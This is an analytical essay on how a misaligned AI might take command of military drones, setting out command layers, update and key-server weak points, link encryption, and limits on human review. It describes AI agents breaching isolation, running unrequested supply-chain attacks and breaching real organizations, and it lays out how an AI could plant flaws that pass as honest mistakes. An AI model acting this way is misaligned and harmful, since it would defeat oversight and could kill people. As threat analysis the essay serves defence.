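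Transformer said in early 2026 that no weapon in use was yet fully autonomous, meaning that people were still involved somewhere between finding a target and hitting it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Ukrainian account of the V2U. By that standard even the Phalanx is not fully autonomous, since a sailor switches it on. The argument about takeover depends less on the V2U's exact record than on the fact that cheap drones can now carry the necessary software. It is less clear whether that software chooses targets well enough for an army to trust it.

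A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up the work, without a person steering each one. Swarms matter here because they let one controller direct more weapons. Russia may send hundreds of Geran drones in one night, but they aren't a swarm if each follows its own planned route.

Much of the public evidence on swarms dates from 2024 and comes from people with a commercial interest. Serhiy Kupriienko, the head of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, told journalists that people can hardly manage 10 to 20 drones at once without automation, and that his company's system could let them manage hundreds. The highest figure for actual use in Kirichenko's account comes from an anonymous Ukrainian official, who told Reuters that some long-range attacks involved swarms of up to 20 drones, in which some headed for the target while others distracted or disabled air defences.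 The software planned routes and identified threats under human oversight. Russia describes its Shturm 1.2, a heavy quadcopter, as semi-autonomous.

The evidence for a swarm of about 20 drones as a weapon of war comes from a single unnamed official, and the evidence for a swarm of hundreds is a manufacturer's claim. Armies want the larger kind. In 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize competition for drone swarms that take spoken orders.

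### Why the AI of concern would sit above the weapon

The object-recognition model in a drone takes in an image and outputs boxes around objects, with a score for each. It does not make plans or understand its own situation, including who built it, and Carlsmith's argument requires a power-seeking AI to do both. The model is therefore not the kind of system that would turn on its makers. Its errors can still kill the wrong person, and a fault repeated across thousands of drones could kill a great many people.

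Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, make a similar point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They write that an AI running on the weapon itself needs a narrow task and clear limits, whereas a large language model's broad abilities would make testing much harder for no obvious military benefit. They conclude that the debates over autonomous weapons and the safety of advanced AI concern different problems.

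They are right about the software inside current drones, but a misaligned AI could take command one level up, where it would decide which drones fly and what they attack. It wouldn't need to fit on a drone's computer. It could run in a data centre and send instructions, as long as the drones or their crews accepted them.

Horowitz told Schneider that a cloud-only model cannot power an autonomous weapon of the usual kind, because such a weapon works without a data link. He added that the same model could still plan and direct operations. Keeping a general-purpose AI off the drones therefore does little to stop it from commanding them. Horowitz is not very worried about a rogue swarm, since militaries test their weapons cautiously and a responsible person would have to activate the swarm. He worries more about senior commanders who trust AI tools too much. He is concerned about mistaken advice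 rather than a hostile AI, but a hostile AI would also enter at the level of senior command.

Legal definitions don't capture this level well. Horowitz and Kahn say that software which recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system, because people then decide what to do with the recommendations. In September 2026, a group of government experts at the UN characterized lethal autonomous weapons more broadly, to cover any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the looser wording may cover sensors and analytical software merely because they could supply data for an attack. One sensor might find a target, a separate computer confirm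 it and any of several drones strike it, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. This makes the broader definition hard for lawyers to apply, but it describes the systems an AI would want to command better than one that covers only the drone.

### The layers of command

Someone could direct a drone or change what it does from any of five layers. Layers further from the weapon tend to reach more weapons, but they depend more on other people and machines to carry out an order. The figures in the table are rough estimates for a force like Ukraine's, and the paragraphs below explain them.

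| Layer | What an order can change there | Weapons within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard software | Steering and target of the drone that carries it | 1 |
| Pilot's station | Flight and target of the drones under its control | Usually 1, perhaps 20 with swarm software |
| Unit network | Tasks and targets for a unit's crews | Dozens of flights a day |
| Battle-management system | Targets and orders for many units | Up to 10,000–28,000 flights a day through crews, at most about 1,000 drones directly |
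| Factory or update server | Software in every drone of one model | Hundreds to tens of thousands |

An intruder who changed the onboard software of one drone would control only that drone, usually for a single flight. Taking over an ordinary FPV pilot's station would be only a little more useful. With the swarm software that the Ukrainian official described, one station could give the intruder control of 20 drones.

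Kirichenko describes a drone unit of 150 people that Ukraine's 23rd Mechanized Brigade had near Avdiivka. If they worked in crews of three, the unit had 50 crews. Ukraine has at least 15,000 frontline drone crews and flies an estimated 10,000 to 28,000 strike missions a day, or 0.7 to 1.9 per crew. At that rate the unit would launch about 35 to 95 drones a day. An AI in the unit's network might change the targets on the crews' screens, but it could steer the drones only if the network carried the controls as well as the video.

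A battle-management system combines sensor data, proposes targets and passes orders to many units. The American Maven Smart System, for example, gives commanders a picture of enemy forces and increasingly specific suggestions about what to do. A similar system covering all of Ukraine could in principle influence every one of those 10,000 to 28,000 missions, because crews would fly their drones to the places it marked. It would have much less direct control. On the earlier estimate, only about 430 to 1,150 strike drones are switched on at an average moment, and most of them take orders only from a nearby pilot. Nearly all the influence at this layer works through people, who might notice that a target made no sense. This is also one of the layers where militaries have begun to use general-purpose AI.

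A single change can reach the most drones through the factory or update server, because every drone of the same model may run the same program. How many it reaches depends on how standardized the drones are. Ukraine produced about 9,000 FPV drones per manufacturer in 2025. If each drone waits 30 days before use, about 740 of the average manufacturer's drones are waiting at any time. Large manufacturers have many times more, and the American order for 14,000 drones from Neros would let one company's updates reach all of them. If many brands buy the same guidance module or flight controller, a change to the supplier's software could reach even more drones, across all of those brands.

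Taking command through software updates is slow. An update can't charge a battery or launch a boxed drone, and it takes effect only after somebody installs it and flies the drone. A drone that flies once, a few weeks after it leaves the factory, may never get an update. Stockpiled drones would get several, so a country that stores its drones for years gives more power to whoever writes their software. The Department of Defense wants autonomous weapons to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct unexpected behaviour, and it also lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain as a possible cause of failure. An infiltrator could use the same update channel as the engineers.

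### What autonomy adds and takes away

Autonomy helps a few people direct many drones. Flying 1,000 ordinary FPV drones at once takes 1,000 pilots, but if autonomy lets each person control 20 drones, it takes 50.

An AI gains less from autonomous drones than a human general would. Karnofsky's calculation supposes an AI that can run in millions of copies, which would have no shortage of pilots. But it would struggle to get clear video from every drone and send back commands without delay, through jamming and over long distances. A drone that needs only a target and a signal to start avoids most of that difficulty. It also has no human pilot who might refuse to fly it into a hospital or report that the controls no longer worked.

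The cost is that a drone which stops listening after launch can't receive new orders. Suppose crews launch λ drones an hour and each remains open to new orders for τ hours. The number that anyone can redirect at a given moment is then

N = λ × τ

With 10,000 launches a day, λ is about 417 an hour. An AI that broke into the right network could redirect about 417 drones at once if each accepts signals for a full hour after launch, about 35 if each accepts them for only the first five minutes, and none if each accepts none after launch. A force of drones built to operate without radio, like the V2U, would be almost useless to an intruder who broke in after take-off.

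An AI that broke in before launch would be in a much stronger position. If it controlled the system that assigned targets, it could set the course of all 10,000 drones over the day, and no one could call them back. Russia's long-range drones, which fly preplanned routes, already work much like this. With this kind of autonomy, the period before launch matters most, both for the AI and for the people trying to stop it.

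Drones with a human on the loop are in between. The supervisor of an Altius can stop an attack only if the drone can still receive commands, and an intruder could use the same connection to start one. Armies that want to be able to recall their weapons must keep that link open in flight and rely on encryption and network security to control who uses it.

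## Command links and network security as a barrier

To seize drones, an AI would need them to accept its orders as genuine. Armies have spent decades protecting their command links against human enemies, and an AI would face the same defences. If those defences held, the AI could control drones only if people gave it that control.

### Encryption, authentication and separation

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It hides a drone's video and position from the enemy. But it doesn't by itself stop an outsider from sending orders, because a badly designed receiver may act on whatever arrives. Authentication lets the drone check who sent an order before acting on it.

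A common method adds a short code to each order. The control station feeds the order m and a secret key k into a mathematical function F, and sends the result along with the order:

t = F(k, m)

A control station can protect an order by using a secret key to calculate a code from it and sending the code with the order. The drone holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the two codes differ. An outsider who changes even one digit of the order can't work out the matching code without the key. A counter in each message lets the drone reject a genuine order that an outsider has recorded and sent again.

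A well-made encryption key is practically impossible to guess. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A very intelligent AI would be no better at guessing unless it found a weakness in the mathematics that cryptographers had missed. It would have more success looking for mistakes in the software around the cipher, or for a machine that already holds the key.

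Armies therefore try to keep the machines that hold keys on networks with no connection to the internet. The separation is rarely complete, because maps, software updates and target lists still have to get in, either through a guarded gateway or on a portable drive. Stuxnet reached control computers at Natanz that had no internet connection, but its makers had to write most of its instructions in advance. An AI that smuggled code into an isolated drone network would face the same difficulty. It could not watch events or change its plan unless it also found a way to get data out.

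Variety among drones is a further defence, though armies seldom plan it. A flaw in one Ukrainian company's drones may not exist in another's. On the earlier estimate, an average of about 740 FPV drones from each manufacturer are waiting for use, so an intruder who wanted 100,000 would have to compromise drones from about 135 average manufacturers. Shared parts weaken this defence. If 50 of those companies bought the same flight controller, one flaw in it could affect about 37,000 drones.

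### Jamming, false signals and eavesdropping

News reports use the word "hacked" loosely. An AI can use a weapon to exert physical force only if the weapon carries out the AI's orders, and most recorded attacks on drones gave the attacker far less control than that.

Jamming drowns out the pilot's signal with a stronger one. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot transmits with power P₁ from a distance d₁, and a similar jammer transmits with power P₂ from a distance d₂, the jammer's strength relative to the pilot's at the drone's antenna is

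R = (P₂ / P₁) × (d₁ / d₂)²

If a jammer 500 metres from a drone and a pilot 5 km away transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong when it reaches the drone. The drone may then lose the pilot's signal and crash, fly home or finish its attack alone, but the jammer's owner can't tell it what to do. To jam a drone, an AI would already need to control a transmitter near it.

Spoofing imitates the satellite signals that a drone uses to work out its position, so the drone miscalculates where it is and flies off course. An attacker can steer a drone crudely this way and could send a bomb into the wrong building, but can't launch the drone, arm it or pick a target from its video. Drones that also navigate by camera or by inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own movements, are harder to mislead. Spoofing also normally needs a transmitter within range of the drone.

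An AI that only eavesdropped might learn where a unit is and what its pilots can see. This would help it plan, but the drones would still follow their owners' orders.

An intruder may also disable a weapon without being able to use it. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that connecting a weapon to a network creates a way to defeat it remotely, and that an enemy might shut down an uncrewed force before it reached the battlefield. This would help an AI whose opponents relied on drones, but it would not give the AI a force of its own.

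### How the four kinds of link compare

The table describes typical equipment. Individual models vary, and an army can add protection to any of them.

| Command link | Who can reach it | Main protection | Likely way in for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV radio | Anyone with a transmitter within a few kilometres | Short range, sometimes encryption | The pilot's station, if it is on a network |
| Military satellite | Control centres up to thousands of kilometres away | Encryption, authentication and separate networks | The control centre or the server that issues keys |
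| Mobile network | Potentially any computer with a path to the drone's internet address | Passwords and authentication | The control server |
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot's station | The cable itself | The pilot's station, if it is on a network |

Ukraine built its first FPV drones from hobby radio equipment, which usually pairs one transmitter with one receiver. The pairing mainly stops hobbyists from interfering with each other's aircraft and wasn't designed to stop a military attacker. Makers can add proper encryption, but this makes the equipment somewhat more expensive and complex. Even a poorly protected radio is of little use to a distant AI, because it has a short range and controls only one drone.

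Satellite links cover far greater distances. Pilots in the United States flew Predator drones over Iraq, so an intruder in the right control centre could have reached aircraft on another continent. These links are usually better protected too. With a commercial service such as Starlink, much depends on whether the drone and its control station authenticate each other directly. If they do, an intruder inside the satellite company's network could cut the connection but couldn't forge an order.

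The mobile-network link suits an AI best, because a program can use it without its own transmitter. An intruder might reach a drone with a SIM card from any country, so the owner can't rely on distance for protection and has to secure the software. Proper authentication can still keep intruders out.

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre as it flies. Light in the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam, intercept or imitate. The spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break, but crews accept this where jamming is heavy. If the pilot's equipment isn't on a network, an AI has no way to access the drone remotely.

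Jamming has pushed armies towards fibre-optic cables and onboard autonomy, which have opposite effects on the risk that an intruder seizes a drone. A cable ties each drone to one human pilot, which makes seizure harder. An autonomous drone can work from a single order, which an intruder could send before launch.

### The Predator and the RQ-170

In December 2009, the Pentagon acknowledged that militants had been watching live video from its Predator drones. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi insurgents intercept live video feeds from Predator drones* (2009) reports that they picked up the unencrypted satellite feed with a $26 program available online.

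The Iraqi insurgents who intercepted video from Predator drones did not gain control of any of the aircraft. American officials said the insurgents had not broken into any military communications system. In HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*, a senior defence official adds that there was no evidence they could jam the aircraft or take them over. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) objected to the word "hack" on the same grounds.

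The Pentagon could have closed the gap much earlier. According to De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, senior officers had dismissed the risk in 2004. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) suggests the delay was due to the difficulty of encrypting video when the Predator was designed, the cost, and key management (getting current keys to everyone who needs them). Willison (2009), in *17th December 2009*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some officials also feared encryption would slow the sharing of urgent video with allies. Makers of $1,000 FPV drones have even more reason to keep costs down, and their customers need the drones more quickly.

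Two years later, Iran displayed a captured RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) says that fewer than ten were in operation. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*) that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan.

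American officials and engineers thought a navigation fault had probably brought the RQ-170 down, though they couldn't explain how Iran had got it intact. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted Iran's claim to have hijacked it and quoted an unnamed official who called the claim "ludicrous". Some engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which false satellite signals don't affect. But the experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought that none of the technical hurdles was impossible to overcome, though they doubted Iran could do it.

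The public record doesn't settle the cause. Even the Iranian version doesn't claim a takeover of the command link. *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (Schneier, 2011) quotes the engineer as saying that his side landed the drone "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications". If he was telling the truth, Iran needed its own transmitters just to choose where one unarmed aircraft landed, and it could not have sent that aircraft on a mission.

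### What official testers have achieved

The best public evidence that intruders can take control of weapons comes from the Pentagon's own test teams. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, reviews tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programs that went through operational tests had flaws that could have kept the weapons from carrying out their missions. Test teams took full or partial control with fairly simple tools.

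Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. On another system, a team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system. Many of these systems had badly configured security measures. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One system restricted what ordinary users could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so any user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

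Operators often didn't notice the intrusions. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another rebooted a system, but its users didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

These results don't mean that a remote attacker could have fired the weapons. GAO counts radios and satellites as weapon systems, so testers who took control of a system did not necessarily control a missile. GAO also notes that developers may fix a flaw before a weapon enters service. Some testers had advantages that an outsider would lack, and one system satisfactorily kept out remote users but not insiders or people with physical access. The programs are also far larger than those for cheap FPV drones, with each expected to cost more than $480 million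 to develop or more than $2.79 billion to buy.

In other respects, the tests were less demanding than a real attack could be. One team had only 41 hours with its system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years. Another could not attack the contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon used that network. But program officials complained that testers got more information than a real attacker would have. The test organizations and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that the extra information made up for the limits on the testers' time and money.

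Newer results are somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, rated six of 12 systems survivable, against 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Four others failed and two passed only in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The improvement may be due to chance, since six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time if each still had a 30% probability of passing. "Survivable" also covers physical attack and the ability to keep working, so a failure doesn't show that an intruder could give the system orders.

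Two entries in the same report bear more directly on seizure. One concerns the system that issues digital certificates to users, workstations, servers and other devices on Pentagon networks. A certificate lets one machine prove its identity to another. DOT&E had rated the part that serves machines as not survivable against moderately skilled attackers. The program office dealt with all but one of the problems, but it did no further operational cyber tests of that part before the NSA declared the system fully deployed in April 2025. The certificates do the same job as drone keys, though they are not drone keys themselves, and anyone able to issue false ones could make a hostile computer look trustworthy.

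The other entry concerns the Air Operations Center, the system through which American commanders plan and direct air campaigns. DOT&E has recommended in four successive annual reports that the Air Force test the supply chain for the center's newer software, but the Air Force ran no operational test of it in the 2025 fiscal year. A drone with a secure radio link will still attack the wrong place if this kind of software gives its crew the wrong target.

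The military's network defenders also have a poor record of detecting intruders. In 2019, DOT&E rarely saw them detect a break-in quickly and respond effectively. In its account of the 2022 exercises, DOT&E wrote that years of assessments had borne out the assumption that enemies were already inside Pentagon networks. That assumption is the basis of "zero trust", a design in which each machine keeps checking its users even after they have entered the network.

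Outsiders may soon know less about such weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a later GAO finding that the test office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts. Its remaining staff now cover more programs, some outside their expertise.

As the security of ground networks improves, human attackers may turn to radio. A Pentagon testing official told DefenseScoop that cyberattacks through radio signals were becoming more attractive to adversaries, even though they are harder to carry out. They would be harder still for an AI, which would first have to get access to a transmitter.

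### An AI as the intruder

A capable AI could search enormous amounts of software for mistakes, using many copies of itself at once. It still couldn't guess a 128-bit key or get into a fibre-optic cable from a data centre.

*Path to Astra* (2026) provides some evidence of how well AI systems can break into secure networks. In it, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest on the company's own risk scale. OpenAI restricts the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

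The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install from a supplier it trusts. With drones, the equivalent target would be the factory or update server. But simulated networks may be easier to attack than real ones, and a military supplier may have better defences than those in the test.

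AI agents have also entered real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how a test was scoring them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

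Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that such incidents have involved all the leading AI companies and that some agents have tried to hack government websites. None of these accounts involves a weapon, and a public website is a much easier target than a classified command network. For weapons, the failure of isolation is more worrying. The 1,200 agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, and the organizations that Anthropic's models breached were not meant to be part of any test.

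The number of agents matters too. If each of the 700 agents had worked for only a day, they would have put in 350 times the effort of the two testers who took full control of an American weapon system. A day of an agent's work isn't the same as a day of an expert's, and many agents may have made the same mistakes. But an AI with many copies would hardly face the shortage of time that limited the Pentagon's testers. Using a variety of drone designs would also protect less, since separate groups of copies could study 135 designs at the same time.

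Restricting who may use a model does little against this threat. It keeps the model from criminals and enemy armies, but a misaligned model is already running inside the company that built it. All the incidents that Pistillo and colleagues describe began with AI systems that their developers were using internally. They regard misaligned agents as a new kind of insider, with permissions like an employee's.

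### AI in defence

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have some advantages. An army can give its AI the source code, let it test a drone openly for months, and repair a flaw in every copy of the software at once. An attacker usually has to work without the code and stay hidden. If defenders get capable models first and use them thoroughly, break-ins could become harder even as attackers improve.

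The Pentagon already has to deal with far more flaws than its own testers find. Since 2016 it has invited outside researchers to report weaknesses in its systems. It logged its 50,000th report in March 2024, and DOD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2026) gives a total of 58,981 by February 2026, or about 390 more a month. Slightly over half of the reports, 31,835, required action. An AI could sort such reports quickly and write many of the repairs. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its own software.

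Finding flaws faster helps only if repairs keep up. Suppose testers find ten flaws a month and each takes six months to repair, which leaves 60 known flaws unrepaired at any time. An AI that found 100 a month would raise that backlog to 600 unless repairs also got faster. The military has a poor record of repairing known flaws. In one test that GAO reviewed, developers had corrected only one of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. The program office had a solution but had not implemented it, and it blamed a contractor for this.

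Security flaws may not last as long in cheap drones as in warships. An army that uses up its FPV drones within a month also gets rid of their flawed software, provided the factory has fixed it in the replacements. Stockpiled drones need updates instead, and an army may hesitate to install hurried ones on weapons it could need at short notice.

Defenders also have to trust the AI they use. It would need to read the weapons' code and perhaps change it, so a misaligned AI would be well placed to leave a flaw for later use. Testing may not catch such an AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. People at the AI companies also review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do and leave most of the rest to other AI systems. Armies may be stricter, but they would face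 the same volume of work.

AI will probably make new, well-funded systems harder to break into but do much less to protect old equipment and neglected suppliers. An AI looking for weapons could choose the worst-defended force that was large enough for its purpose.

### The server that holds the keys

A properly authenticated link keeps outsiders from commanding a drone over the air. It protects the connection between the control station and the drone, and on present evidence it may do so very well. No publicly known compromise involved an outsider breaking a sound cipher and taking command of an armed drone.

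Encrypting a command link does not protect the computers at the operator's end. To send orders, a control server must hold the keys or be able to use them, so an intruder who takes over the server doesn't need to break the encryption. The server attaches the correct authentication code to the intruder's order, and the drone cannot distinguish it from an officer's. Similarly, an intruder who takes over an update server can use its digital signature to make every drone of one model accept the intruder's software as genuine.

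Engineers can limit the damage by storing keys in a chip that uses them without revealing them, so that an intruder can't copy them. But while the intruder controls the server, it can still use the chip to approve orders. A weapon's owners can also build limits into hardware that no update can change, so that the weapon rejects certain orders, such as one to fly outside a set area, whoever sends them.

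Dividing the command keys among several servers also makes it harder for an AI to seize a whole drone force. If one server commands a force of 10,000 drones and an AI has a 30% chance of breaking into it, the AI has a 30% chance of getting every drone. (All the numbers in this example except the size of the force are invented.) If 20 servers each command 500 drones with separate keys, and the AI has a 30% chance of breaking into each one independently of the others, it still gets about 3,000 drones on average, but its chance of getting all 10,000 drops to 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion.

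This independence is hard to achieve. If all 20 servers run the same software, one flaw may give an attacker access to all of them, and the chance of losing the whole force rises back towards 30%. Commanders also want to see the whole battle at once and move drones quickly between units, which pushes them to reconnect the servers. Dividing the keys among servers gives no protection if the army itself installs the same AI on all of them.

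## Weapons command given to AI by militaries

An AI that a military installs in its own command system has an account, a connection to the right networks and a job that gives it a reason to use them, so it doesn't have to break any encryption. How much force it could direct depends on that job, which might be to advise an officer, draft an order for the officer to send, send orders itself, or change the code that weapons run.

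By December 2026 the United States had programmes covering all of these jobs, though some were still tests or plans.

| Programme | Status | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Launched 25 June 2026 | Advises commanders on targets and courses of action |
| Commercial models on classified networks | Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | Advises, and could draft orders |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Competition since January 2026, results unpublished | Turns a commander's words into orders for machines |
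| Scout AI's Fury | Company test, at least a year from readiness | Plans an attack and sends the orders |
| AI-assisted software development | Rules in force since 8 September 2026 | Writes and changes code |
| Army Cyber Command agents | Expanding since April 2026 | Work on military networks while people check them |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed 30 September 2026 | None of its own; would put drone programmes under one headquarters |

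### Advice on targets

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders make every decision.

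MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and that their first uses include predictive targeting. The Pentagon wants to offer them through one common network so units don't have to build their own tools, but this could let one misaligned model advise many headquarters at once.

The Pentagon has also been putting commercial AI models on its secure networks. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies, which the television station KTNV listed as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not included after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use. The Washington Times (2026) noted that it was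 unclear what "lawful operational use" would mean in practice.

The agreements mention help with data and decisions but do not mention sending orders to weapons. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the main change is that the parts of American military AI are becoming connected. It used to consist of separate projects, such as image recognition. Now the most advanced models, cloud computing and operational data are starting to come together inside classified networks, where the military can keep upgrading the models.

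### Orders to machines

The Pentagon's $100 million swarm competition aims to produce an "orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) defines this as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution".

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that one team uses Noda AI's software to control the drones and an open-source OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. People familiar with the plan said the model would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. But a diagram in the team's bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines.

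Translation at that point can involve judgement. One of the Pentagon's sample commands, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", leaves little to interpret, and the operator can watch whether the uncrewed boats go east. But an order to protect a convoy requires deciding where the boats go and what counts as a threat. Several people told Bloomberg that they worried about generative AI turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop.

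OpenAI's limits apply only to its own part of the work. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working across their entire project. The later phases of the competition include finding and attacking targets. The organizers planned a six-month contest, and in November, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the results would become public only when it ended.

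Differences between makes of drone would slow down an intruder but not an AI inside the orchestrator, which has to work with many makes.

Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a test by the American start-up Scout AI. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the plan to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and launched the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck. No person intervened in real time.

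Scout AI is developing Fury, a system in which a general planner sends the orders. That makes it the closest to the AI that Khursheed and Turner worry about. The design is closely related to running a large language model on a weapon, in which Horowitz and Kahn saw no obvious military benefit. The evidence for Fury is a company demonstration against one truck at a closed site. Scout AI, which already held four Pentagon contracts, estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development.

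The Pentagon also wants to bring its drone forces together under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

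The command's approved mission is to build, supply and integrate uncrewed forces, with no mention of putting an AI in charge. But the command could replace many separate arrangements with shared ones. Max Strasiser, who helps run the project setting up the command, also promotes the orchestrator, which he says is meant to move from "standalone platforms to a coordinated operational force". If the command used one orchestrator for all its drones, an AI inside that software could reach far more weapons than one inside a brigade's network.

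### Access to code and networks

A change at the factory or update server can reach more drones than any other kind of intrusion. The Pentagon now encourages its developers to use AI to write software, under an instruction described in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires it to go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used, so that if a model later proved untrustworthy, the Pentagon could trace the software written with it.

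These rules should catch many ordinary mistakes, but a planted flaw is harder to catch, partly because someone must decide in advance which functions affect security. A misaligned AI might hide the flaw in a routine that the team may not treat as critical, such as one that reads map files. It could also make the flaw look like an honest mistake, so a reviewer who found it would have no reason to suspect the rest of the AI's work.

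Army Cyber Command is using AI agents to help run and defend the Army's networks and attack those of its enemies, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all of the work still had a human in the loop. These agents don't command drones, but a misaligned agent could use its legitimate access to look for a way into the networks that control them.

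American announcements reveal little about how far other armed forces have gone. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, includes case studies of efforts by Ukraine, Britain and the United States to buy military AI faster. Russia's V2U and Israel's Harpy carry their own narrow software, so they are poor evidence of whether either country has a general-purpose AI in its headquarters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. If one of them found a useful way to command weapons with AI, the others might soon learn of it.

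### From adviser to commander

An AI that only gives advice can still determine what a headquarters does. In a hypothetical case, sensors and units send a headquarters 10,000 reports a day. Its officers can't read them all, so an AI reads them and picks out 200 possible targets. The officers are unlikely to choose a target that the AI left out.

For each target, the AI then summarizes the evidence and recommends what to do. The officer decides, but chooses from a list the AI wrote.

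Whether the officer can check the list depends on time. If the AI makes N recommendations a day, each takes c minutes to check against the original evidence, and the officers have H minutes a day for checking, then the share they can check is

f = H / (N × c), up to a maximum of 1

If an AI recommends 200 targets a day, six officers who each spend eight hours a day on checks, at 20 minutes per check, can examine 144 of them, or 72%. If a faster AI recommends 1,000 a day, the share drops to about 14%. The officers must then approve the rest without checking them or let those targets go, and in a war they will be reluctant to let targets go.

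Military leaders want faster decisions. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the overall goal as enabling "human decisions at machine speed". A person can approve a recommendation that quickly but can't review the evidence behind it, so another machine would have to do the checking.

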